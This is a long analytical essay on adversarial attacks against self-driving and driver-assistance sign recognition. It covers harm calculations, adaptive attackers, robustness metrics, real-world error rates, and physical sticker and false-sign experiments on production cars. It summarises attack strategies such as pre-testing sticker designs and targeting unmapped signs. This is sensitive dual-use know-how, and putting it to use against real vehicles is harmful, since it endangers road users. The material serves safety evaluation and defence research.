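Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95% of the streets stayed open, although in one run the cars happened to block over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood south of Central Park. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size, and far fewer junctions could still reach a hospital or fire station. Beyond about 20 per kilometre, nearly every street was blocked and more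 stopped cars made little difference. So harm grows faster than the number of failures up to a point, then more slowly.

A sticker on one stop sign would not have this effect. It fools many cars, so their errors are highly correlated, but the cars arrive one after another over two days, and their crashes add up as in the original calculation. If the first crash leads someone to remove the sticker, the correlation may even reduce the expected harm, because the cars that would have failed later no longer do. To stop cars all over a city at once, an attacker would have to reach something they all depend on at the same moment, such as a software update. That is a computer break-in and has little to do with reading signs, though fleets have also stopped together without an attack.

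### What becomes of the backup

Engineers protect a car against errors by giving it more than one way to detect a stop sign. Suppose the camera misses 1% of signs and the map lacks 2% of them. If these errors are independent, the car misses only 0.02% of signs (0.01 × 0.02). An attacker who reliably fools the camera leaves the car with only the map, so it misses 2% of signs, a hundred times as many.

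This multiplier is one divided by the camera's natural error rate, so it is largest for the most accurate cameras. Cutting the camera's error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes natural double failures ten times rarer but does not reduce double failures under an attack that always fools the camera. Cutting the map's error rate by the same factor makes double failures ten times rarer in both cases. A designer concerned about attacks should therefore care most about the parts that an attacker cannot reach.

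The backup also reduces harm from attacks. In the crash calculation, adding the map cuts natural harm from 10 crashes to 0.2 and attack harm from 25 to 0.5, because in both cases the map catches 98% of the camera's misses. Attack harm is still 2.5 times natural harm. That ratio rises if the attacker can find out which signs the map lacks, such as a temporary stop sign at roadworks, and puts stickers only on those. The map then catches none of the misses the attack causes, so if those sites are equally dangerous, attack harm goes back up to 25 crashes while natural harm stays at 0.2.

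*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, a 2025 study of simulated junctions, varied how often a car fails to perceive a hazard and how often its driving software then makes the wrong decision. By far the most important input was how often the software decides wrongly when perception has worked. What it does after a perception failure hardly mattered, because such failures were rare. This is a sensible guide to where to spend effort on natural errors, but the average hides the effect of an attack. An attack makes perception failures common at one site, so what the software does after them determines whether people get hurt there. Suppose the car crashes once in a million passes when it perceives the hazard and once in a thousand when it does not, and that it misses one hazard in 10,000. Perception failures then account for only about a tenth of the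 crashes. At a junction where an attacker makes the car miss every hazard, the risk is about 900 times the usual level.

Natural failures are not fully independent either. If the failures of two checks with error rates of 1% and 2% have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together 0.16% of the time, eight times the independent figure. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends backups that work in different ways for this reason. It cites the North American power cut of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the main ones. It adds that it matters whether two checks make the same mistake. The car can at least detect a problem if one camera reads a speed limit of 50 and another reads 80, but not if both wrongly read 80. An appearing attack that works on both cameras produces this agreement.

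### Attackers who respond to defences

The calculation treats A, q and s* as fixed numbers, but an attacker can change all three after seeing what the defender does. It also treats q as an average, which may be too low for an attacker who prepares. Suppose half of all sticker designs work on every pass and the other half never work. The average q is 50%, but an attacker who owns the right car can test the designs on a quiet road and throw away the bad ones, which raises q to 100% and doubles the expected crashes.

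Brown and Cox work through a similar case about terrorism. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. If these probabilities are fixed, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B, which saves 540,000 lives on average.

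Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. The attacker uses B the six times in ten that it will work, and switches to A the other four times. Protecting heavily against B, which leaves no protection against A, still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The advice based on the defender's probabilities was wrong, even though the probabilities were correct, because the attacker acted on better information.

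Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender has the overall figures but does not know that some of the attackers are much more skilled than the others:

| Attackers | Success with method A | Success with method B |
|---|---|---|
| All (what the defender sees) | 46% | 11% |
| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Unskilled | 5% | 10% |

Both skilled and unskilled attackers succeed about twice as often with method B as with method A. A looks far more dangerous only because skilled attackers have mostly used A and unskilled ones B. If the defender protects against A and the attackers move to B, a larger share of attacks will succeed. A carmaker that studied a list of past sign tampering could make the same mistake, since the list would show which methods people had chosen, not which would work best once the usual one stopped working.

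Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids those at the top, which makes the ranking wrong as soon as it is published. The analysts they criticised had suggested that intelligence experts could allow for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the experts do not.

Adversarial risk analysis is an attempt to put such an opponent into the calculation. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed it in 2009 to fix the faults of both conventional risk analysis and game theory, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), and other researchers have since applied it to piracy, terrorism and computer security. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain the method from the point of view of one defender:

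1. List the possible defences and the possible attacks.
2. For each combination, estimate the chance of each outcome by ordinary risk analysis, and decide how bad each outcome would be.
3. Imagine a large number of possible attackers, whose aims, beliefs and resources vary as widely as the defender's uncertainty about them.
4. Work out the best attack for each imagined attacker. The share of them who choose an attack is the estimate of its probability.
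5. Choose the defence with the best expected result.

If real attackers can see the defence before they act, the defender has to repeat the fourth step for each defence.

Attackers' ability to switch methods can change which defence a carmaker should choose. Of the 100 attackers in the crash calculation, suppose that 60 use stickers and 40 remove the sign, and that each causes 0.25 crashes on average. The carmaker can pay for a detector that makes stickers work a tenth as often, or for a better map that halves the crashes from both methods. If the attackers don't change methods, the detector reduces the 25 crashes to 11.5 and the map reduces them to 12.5, so the detector is better. But if 50 of the 60 sticker users respond to the detector by removing signs instead, it leaves 22.75 crashes. The map gives them no reason to switch, so it still leaves 12.5 and is the better choice. A carmaker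 could use this calculation to apply Gilmer and colleagues' point about substitution when comparing two budgets.

Banks and colleagues prefer this approach to game theory, which generally assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible and so recommends expensive protection. They argue that real opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating, which is also a fair complaint about a worst-case model. They admit that none of their criticisms of game theory is decisive. Their own method has a serious weakness in the third step, because somebody has to decide what the imagined attackers want. The defender may not even know how the attacker makes decisions, a problem Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) also warns that the model grows exponentially for realistic problems, and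 that the defender's model of the attacker's reasoning is typically just as large.

Brown and Cox prefer not to assign a single probability to each attack. Their caution seems justified for road signs, because so little is known about who would attack them and why. The simulated attackers would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses. They are still useful for comparing defences, since the map in the example remains the better choice as long as at least five of the 60 sticker users switch.

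Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. A printed sticker cannot change, so a carmaker that finds one can train the detector on it and send the improved software to every car, which ends the attack everywhere. The advantage lasts only until somebody tests new stickers on the new software. An attacker who wants to cause many errors over several weeks therefore has to keep making new stickers, but a single crash may happen before the carmaker has seen the first one.

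### Between the average and the worst case

An attacker who picks the junction at random does average harm, and one who always finds the most dangerous junction does the worst possible harm. Most real attackers would presumably fall between the two. Researchers who study how small changes to a picture affect image classifiers have the same problem, and several groups have proposed measures that fall between the average and the worst case.

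Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a sliding scale. They consider every allowed change to a picture and the classifier's loss for each, a number that rises as the classifier gives less weight to the right answer. They raise each loss to the power r, take the average, and then take the r-th root:

score = (average of lossʳ)^(1/r)

When r is 1, the score is the ordinary average of the losses. As r grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest one matters. Suppose one change in a thousand gives a loss of 10 and the rest give 0. The score is then 0.01 for r = 1, 0.32 for r = 2, 5.0 for r = 10 and 9.3 for r = 100.

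The choice of r can decide which classifier looks best. The table shows the scores on CIFAR-10 photographs when each colour value could shift by up to 0.03. Lower scores are better. The last column gives the loss when an attack algorithm searched for the worst change.

| Training method | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
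| On random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| On attacks | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The classifier trained on attacks is the worst of the three on average, the second best at r = 10, and the best from r = 100 onwards. Training on random noise would suit someone who expected only slightly unlucky noise, but not someone who expected even a moderately capable attacker.

Random testing also underestimates the score when r is large. With 500 random changes per picture, Rice and colleagues estimated the ordinary classifier's score at r = 1,000 as 1.2. A method that deliberately moves towards changes with high losses gave 5.0, and the attack algorithm found changes with far higher losses.

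Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that nobody can say what a value such as r = 100 means in practice, and that the score is too slow to compute during training. They set a tolerance instead. With a tolerance of 1%, a classifier meets the standard for a picture if it classifies the picture correctly under at least 99% of the allowed changes. This is much easier to explain to a regulator, but an attacker would look for changes in the remaining 1%. In their *PRBench* comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained by this kind of method met the 99% standard on 93% of the pictures it had classified correctly before any change. Under one strong attack, it got none right. They also found that Robey and colleagues' code had counted pictures the classifier got wrong even when unchanged, and they corrected this in their own tests.

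A newer training method moves even further from the worst case. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses adversarial training but gives less weight to the attacks that fool the classifier most badly. The weight falls exponentially with the loss, so at one setting an attack with a loss of 3 gets about a seventh of the weight of one with a loss of 1. This improves the classifier's chance of withstanding a random change, which is the right aim for natural errors. The method seems a poor choice against attackers who can search for the worst change and reuse it.

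All of these measures except the worst case depend on an assumption about which changes are likely. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the single assumption with a set of plausible ones and report the lowest success rate that any of them gives. They prove that the result lies between the worst-case score and the score for any one assumption in the set. If the set has no limits, the result equals the worst case, because the set then includes the assumption that the most damaging change happens every time. The method is close to what Brown and Cox recommend for terrorism, and it has the same difficulty, which is that somebody still has to decide what belongs in the set.

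These measures all concern changes to a picture and leave out the danger of the junction where the car sees it. The same idea works for junctions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a miss causes a crash one time in a thousand at one junction in 2,000, and one time in two million everywhere else, which gives the original average of one in a million. An attacker who looks at one random junction can expect average harm. One who looks at 100 and picks the worst can expect about 49 times the average, and one who looks at 1,000 can expect about 394 times, just short of the break-even point of 400. Looking at 1,000 junctions on foot is a lot of work, but a public map of past crashes would make it much easier.

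## How often cars misread the road without interference

The 1% natural error rate in the crash calculation was a made-up number. Measured rates for real cars run from under 1% to more than 90%, depending on what the testers counted and where they drove.

### Speed limits in three new cars

Since 2024 the European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car. The system works out the current speed limit from a camera, a map or both, shows it to the driver, and reacts if the car exceeds it. In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published a road test of three of these systems. The fullest account is Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Thatcham's team drove the cars a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road over more than three weeks. They scored each car by the share of the distance over which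 it displayed the right limit, and by the share of limit changes it got right.

| Car | Right by distance | Right by event |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow reactions do not explain the gap. Thatcham says the three systems represent about 10% of those in new cars, so other cars could do better or worse.

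The two scores differ because most errors end long before the next speed limit change. On a 100-kilometre route with 20 changes, a car that gets five wrong is 75% accurate by event. If it shows the old limit for 400 metres after each of those five changes and then corrects itself, it is wrong for two kilometres, so it is 98% accurate by distance. Adding 100 kilometres of motorway with no changes would raise the distance score to 99% and leave the event score at 75%.

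If every error starts at a change of limit, then

share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of an error / average distance between changes)

In Thatcham's results, the ratio in brackets is about a third for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. So the Tesla got far more changes wrong than the BMW but seems to have corrected itself sooner, and their distance scores were almost equal.

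The event score is the more useful of the two for comparison with attacks, because tampering with a sign also causes an error at one particular sign. But the score depends on what counts as an event. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that no British road has, such as 5 or 100 mph. A tester who checks only the real changes in speed limit will miss a false limit that appears between them. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, avoids this problem in its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) by also counting any change on the display as an event.

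### What the EU's 90% rule guarantees

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the approval test. The car drives 400 kilometres on public roads, with at least a quarter of the distance each in towns, on rural roads, and on motorways or similar roads. It must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

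A car can meet this standard and still make a mistake at every speed limit sign in town. Suppose the route includes 100 kilometres of urban road, where the limit changes every kilometre, and the car shows the wrong limit for the first 200 metres after each change. The car is right for 80% of the urban distance. If it makes no mistakes elsewhere, it is right for 95% of the route and passes, even though its urban event score is zero. An examiner might object because the regulation also says that the car should adopt each limit within a "reasonable distance", but it gives no number.

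A separate test partly makes up for this. Examiners put up at least three different numerical signs that are missing from the car's map, and the car must display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign. With only three signs, a car that misread one sign in four at random would still pass about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

The requirements also apply only in good conditions. They exclude badly faded, bent or vandalised signs, signs partly hidden by leaves or snow, blinding sun, fog and heavy rain, which are common causes of natural errors. If a limit depends on the time of day, the car may assume whatever is most usual. The Commission acknowledges that cars will encounter vandalised and manipulated signs, and says the driver is always responsible. The 90% rule therefore guarantees a decent average for clear signs in clear weather, but gives little indication of how the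 car will read any one sign.

### Lane keeping in heavy traffic

AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) comes closest to providing a baseline for lane keeping. The American motoring organisation tested five cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision. Testers drove each car for an average of 342 miles on highways around Los Angeles in heavy daytime traffic. They recorded 533 notable events, an average of one every 3.2 miles, and had to intervene in 85% of them.

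Most of these events were not misreadings of the road. The most common was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in, and in 71 cases the car failed to set off again after a stop. Inadequate lane centring accounted for 151 events, one every 11.3 miles, and the testers corrected 110 of them. The lane-centring count mixes perception errors with control errors, because a car can detect the lane correctly and still steer badly. However, some of the 57 cases in which the system switched itself off may have begun when it lost track of the lane markings.

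The cars averaged only 21 miles an hour. At that speed, a car with a one-degree heading error takes roughly five seconds to leave its lane, compared with less than two at 67 miles an hour. AAA's rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger of lane errors on an open motorway, where the number of errors and the time to correct them would be different.

### Stop signs and traffic lights

Comparable figures for stop signs are harder to find. The best available are in *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla assembled to get Full Self-Driving (Supervised) approved in Europe. Despite its name, the software is a driver-assistance system. Between June and November 2025, trained safety drivers tested it repeatedly on fixed routes in six European cities. A test counted as a failure if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal.

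| Feature | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Digital speed sign | 3,539 | 68 | 1.9% |
| School zone | 652 | 3 | 0.5% |

The camera may have missed fewer than 7% of the stop signs, because the car may have detected a sign but braked too late, or the driver may have intervened out of caution. It could also have missed more, because a car that missed a sign but stopped behind a queue would have passed. Tesla also chose difficult routes and warns that they are not representative of ordinary driving.

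There were also far fewer than 2,707 stop signs, because the cars drove the same six routes 611 times. Tesla's margin of error, about one percentage point either way, is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if every test were independent. The daytime results are split into six groups, apparently one for each city. In the four groups with stop signs, the failure rate ranges from 1.4% to 11.9%. The worst group has 69 failures in 582 tests, which looks like 97 runs past the same six signs. The car may have failed about 12% of the time at each sign, or 71% of the time at one and never at the other five.

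The difference matters for Goodfellow's argument, which relies on natural errors being scattered and an attacker's errors being concentrated. Some natural errors are concentrated too. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, describes daily driving in Queensland with the same Tesla system. The car began weaving from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. Zheng's team recorded more than 500 events that needed an intervention or exposed an important limitation, most in everyday situations.

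Where speed limits apply only at certain times, such as in school zones, the team had to intervene more than 90% of the time. Tesla's failure rate for European school zones was 0.5%. The countries differ, and the software versions and the testers' reasons for intervening may differ too, but the rates are nearly two hundredfold apart, so it would be rash to use either for a third country.

### What the rates leave out

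Showing 30 in a 50 zone and showing 50 in a 30 zone count as the same error, though the second is usually more dangerous. The count also doesn't show how large each error was. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low. The BMW made fewer errors, but they were much larger.

The Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, found that a Tesla with Full Self-Driving erred mainly towards driving too fast. The group drove the car for about 400 kilometres in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The car broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h stretches that the group tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h.

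The car's screen showed that it had recognized the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. The camera had read the signs correctly, so the error came from the map or from the software that combines map and camera data. A sticker on one of those signs might have changed nothing, because the car was already ignoring a correct reading. Thatcham's results also mix causes. Al-Ani said that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data were worse, and with LED signs, which sounds more like a camera problem. Only errors that begin with the camera are a fair baseline for comparison with attacks on signs.

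Tesla describes a function that lets the car exceed the speed limit it has determined to keep up with traffic, and presents this as a correction for wrong limits. The car can therefore speed even when it has read the limit correctly, and some misread limits never affect its speed.

None of these tests measures harm per error, either. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests of all kinds. That is reassuring about the system when a trained driver is ready to take over, but it does not show what would have happened at the 191 stop signs if nobody had intervened.

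### Why many harmless errors do not settle the matter

The measured rates support part of Gilmer and colleagues' argument. If 100,000 cars each passed ten changes of speed limit a day and were wrong as often as the MG, together they would display about 257,000 wrong limits a day. Someone who tampered with one sign and fooled all 500 of these cars that passed it would add only about 370 to that total, since the other cars would have been wrong anyway. That increase of 0.14% would be too small to notice in the total.

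But expected harm also depends on the harm each error causes, and a long run of harmless errors is weak evidence of how much harm an error would cause at a place an attacker chose. Suppose one natural miss in a thousand happens where a crash is likely. A sample of 191 independent misses then has an 83% chance of including none of those (0.999 to the power of 191), so testers would probably find nothing alarming even if such places existed.

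The high rates also come from speed-limit recognition, which mostly advises the driver. A wrong number on the dashboard does little harm while a person controls the speed and can see the sign. The MG's error rate for speed limits and the mildness of those errors are therefore not evidence that a missed stop sign would be harmless in a driverless car.

### Drivers who stop paying attention

A driver who passes ten changes of limit a day would see two or three wrong limits in the MG and about one in the BMW. "This is exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off," Al-Ani told Auto Express. Thatcham doesn't say how many people do this. The European Commission requires manufacturers to report how much driving happens with the system off and how often drivers override it, which is a better way to find out. The system switches back on every time the car starts, so anyone who wants it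 off has to turn it off on each trip.

Drivers who ignore the display are protected from false limits, including those caused by an attacker, but they also miss correct warnings. The protection is weaker when the car acts on the reading by itself. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, explains that an implausible limit can cause sudden braking or acceleration if the speed-limit system controls the cruise control. Al-Ani wants carmakers to filter out limits that do not exist in the country. That would remove the phantom 100 mph limit, but not a false 50 in a 30 zone, which a sensible attacker would aim for.

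Fewer errors can make drivers less careful. In AAA's test, notable events came every 2.3 miles in cars that require hands on the wheel and every 7.2 miles in cars that allow hands off. AAA's testers were looking for faults, but an owner who hasn't had to correct the car for weeks will probably watch it less closely. Each error may therefore do more harm as errors become rarer, so halving errors need not halve crashes.

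Frequent errors also make tampering harder to discover. If a car misreads one in four speed limits, a driver who notices that it displays the wrong limit near an altered sign has no particular reason to report it.

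## Attack experiments on cars sold to the public

Error rates measured on ordinary roads concern unaltered signs, so an attack's success rate, q in the crash calculation, can only come from experiments that show a car an altered or false sign. Researchers argued about these attacks for about two years before anyone reported fooling a production car's sign recognition.

### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the attacks known at the time would fail against a moving car. They printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate the view from a car some metres away from a full-sized sign. At 0.5 metres YOLO, a widely used detector, found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those with the most effective alteration. At 1.5 metres it found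 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, because the fine pattern that had disrupted detection was no longer visible. Lu and colleagues concluded that an approaching car would read such a sign correctly in most of its pictures. They expected these attacks to become "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless somebody found a pattern that worked from most distances and angles.

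The detector missed 72% of unaltered signs, so its results are weak grounds for reassurance. One of the six sets of altered signs also went against the conclusion, since the detector found only about two of its 30 signs at 1.5 metres, compared with nine of the 30 originals.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed stickers to fool an image classifier from a range of distances and angles. They arranged black and white stickers on a real stop sign to look like graffiti. A neural network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

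In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos, and both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Their explanation was that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier, which receives a picture already cropped to the sign and only has to name it. Cropping and resizing make a distant sign look much like a near one, so the changes in appearance that were supposed to defeat the attack hardly occur. A detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and it draws its box so imprecisely that the stickers appear in a slightly different place within the box each time.

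Both sides could be right, because they were making different claims. Eykholt and colleagues had said that detectors were outside the scope of their paper. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, and they included the word "currently" in their title. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues published stickers that hid a stop sign from the detector YOLO, with a reported success rate of 63.5%. Wang and colleagues later reproduced the attack and got 60.5%.

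More tests on laboratory networks could not have shown how cars sold to the public would respond on the road. Carmakers keep their software secret, so each result applied only to the laboratory network tested, and another network could give the opposite result. The tests also measured the share of frames misread, which does not show what a car does after combining many frames.

### The first tests on a production car

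Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, put altered speed limit signs around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove a production car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign recognition system. About 40% of the altered signs fooled it.

That figure is a share of signs the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to work. They had started with about 1,500 designs, tried them on a laboratory model, and printed only a small selection. Before this screening, they had expected fewer than 5% to transfer to the car. The figure also depends on what counts as success. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when the car ignored the altered sign, because they saw this as a valid way to deal with such attacks. A hiding attack, however, aims for that result. The researchers also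 counted it as a success when the sign recognition froze for about a minute, an unplanned effect.

A sign that fooled the car did so on almost every lap, at different speeds and in different light, which may be the most useful finding. Success seems to depend much more on which design is used on which car than on chance on each pass. This makes it realistic to assume, as in the crash calculation, that an attacker can test designs in advance and keep the ones that work.

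### Four cars on a car park roof

Morgulis and colleagues had tested one car, and two later papers that included tests on commercial cars had also used one each. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent models, each from a different best-selling brand. One car could recognize both stop signs and speed limits, one only stop signs, and two only speed limits. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers name five candidate models without revealing which four they tested.

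Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred from one laboratory model to another with real printed signs. These dated from 2018 (by Eykholt and colleagues), 2019 and 2022. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. They made two versions of each attack, using a different laboratory model for each, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

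The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each set-up. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign meant at any time before the car passed it. No map could have contained these temporary signs, so the cars had to rely on their cameras.

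Every car displayed the unaltered signs in all three runs. The attacks gave 30 combinations of design, sign and car:

| Attack published in | Original success against other models | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

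Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6%.

Laboratory success rates did not predict which attack would work best on the cars. The attack with the highest laboratory rate failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle that they did not identify. The attack with the lowest rate had two versions, one of which hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. That success did not carry over to the speed limit sign, which car 2 recognized despite all six designs.

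### What 6.67% is a share of

The 6.67% figure is the share of test combinations in which an attack worked, not the share of cars on the road that a sticker can fool. At least one attack fooled one in four of the cars tested, and one of the two that recognize stop signs. The share of cars on the road that are vulnerable depends on how many have the same software as car 2, and the researchers have not said which car that is.

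The 6.67% figure is the q of an attacker who picks one of these designs and one of these cars at random. In the invented crash calculation, that q would reduce attack crashes from 25 to about 3, fewer than the 10 from natural errors. But an attacker who owned car 2 and kept only a design that worked on it would have a q near 100%, which would give 50 crashes. This is about fifteen times the random attacker's q, so a low average success rate is not very reassuring when an attacker can test designs first.

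Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works in half of all passes would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Together, the 84 failed runs make it unlikely that many of these attacks work often, but they do not show that any particular one is harmless. The tests are even less suited to measuring natural errors. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 runs, which would happen nearly half the time even if they missed one sign in 20.

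Experiments like these measure what an attacker can do, not how often attacks happen, even if an incident database lists the demonstration. An attacker who found that the stickers failed could remove the sign instead, which is simpler.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

Wang and colleagues suspected that a major reason for the low rate was that three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

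In their example, an attack always fails in one half of the approach to a sign and always works in the other, so a paper that averages over all frames would report a success rate of 50%. If it is a hiding attack, the car detects the real sign in the half where the attack fails, stores it, and displays it at the right time, so the success rate that matters is 0%. If it is an appearing attack, the car detects the false sign in the half where the attack works and stores it, so the success rate that matters is 100%.

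More generally, let f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₘ be the attack's success rates at the *m* moments when the car could store a sign. If the moments are independent, then

hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the success rate is 50% at each of five moments, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Wang and colleagues prove that hiding is never easier than appearing when the two have equal success rates at each moment.

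They then recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks on the laboratory models for which their inventors had designed them:

| Attack published in | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six other laboratory models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the car park roof. The 2019 paper also included an appearing attack, which, allowing for memory, would succeed 64.2% of the time on the same six models, compared with 12.4% for the paper's hiding attack. These figures are calculations, because Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars.

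But memory can't be the whole explanation. Car 2, the only one the attacks fooled, does keep stop signs in memory, so those two designs must have hidden the sign for the entire approach. Car 1 dropped a stop sign from memory within 20 seconds, yet no attack fooled it. Its software may differ too much from the laboratory models the researchers used to design the attacks.

### False signs on two production cars

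*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* provides the missing test of an appearing attack on real cars. The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past pictures that imitate logos or street art. They placed the pictures straight ahead or to one side and made ten runs in each set-up, while a passenger watched the displays. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. After each run, the researchers moved the car away to clear its memory, so that one success could not carry over to the next.

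The difference between 97% and 6.67% is in the direction expected from the memory argument, but besides the type of attack, the two experiments also differed in the cars, the signs and the age of the attacks. In a computer test with eight detectors, the new pictures had an average success rate of 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for those from the 2019 appearing attack. Much of the 97% may therefore come from better transfer to unfamiliar software.

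Sign memory could still help this attack in poor conditions. At night, a laboratory detector found the false stop sign in only 47.8% of frames. The researchers expect a car with sign memory to display the sign anyway, because a few seconds of driving contain many frames.

People were less likely than cars to mistake the picture for a real sign. Of 121 participants, 21% thought it contained a real sign, so most drivers would probably not brake for it. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, which weakens the claim that such pictures go unnoticed, although the other 59% might not report it to anyone.

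A false 5 km/h limit is also a rather convenient target for a demonstration. Software could reject it on a motorway by comparing the reading with the type of road. A false warning about children crossing, or a false limit of 50 km/h where the real limit is 80, would be more likely to pass such a check.

### From a wrong reading to wrong driving

All these tests on production cars measured only what the sign recognition reported or displayed. Few papers have studied whether a car then drives wrongly. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers in which researchers judged attacks by the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and kept 21 of 9,748 search results. Many of the others were off the subject or came from venues they excluded, so the ratio means little, but 21 is few for a field with so many published attacks.

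In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed stop signs with adversarial stickers at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then put these detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The most effective existing attack had hidden the sign in 71% of cases on average, but none of the existing attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed.

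The averages were misleading because they weighted every distance equally. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack worked well when the sign was far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the car was tracking the sign while it still had room to stop.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle. The share of runs in which the simulated car passed the stop line rose from zero to about 70%, averaged over six pairings of detector and speed. They left out three other pairings, apparently because natural errors alone meant the car sometimes failed to stop even for an unaltered sign.

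The original result of zero also depended on the braking and tracking settings. With gentler braking and a different published setting for the tracking software, one of the old attacks made the car run the sign in half of the trials. A safe result for one car may therefore not hold for another with the same detector but different brakes or tracking rules.

Against one detector, the redesigned attack succeeded more often at higher speeds, rising from 10% of runs at 25 mph to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller, and has less time to do so.

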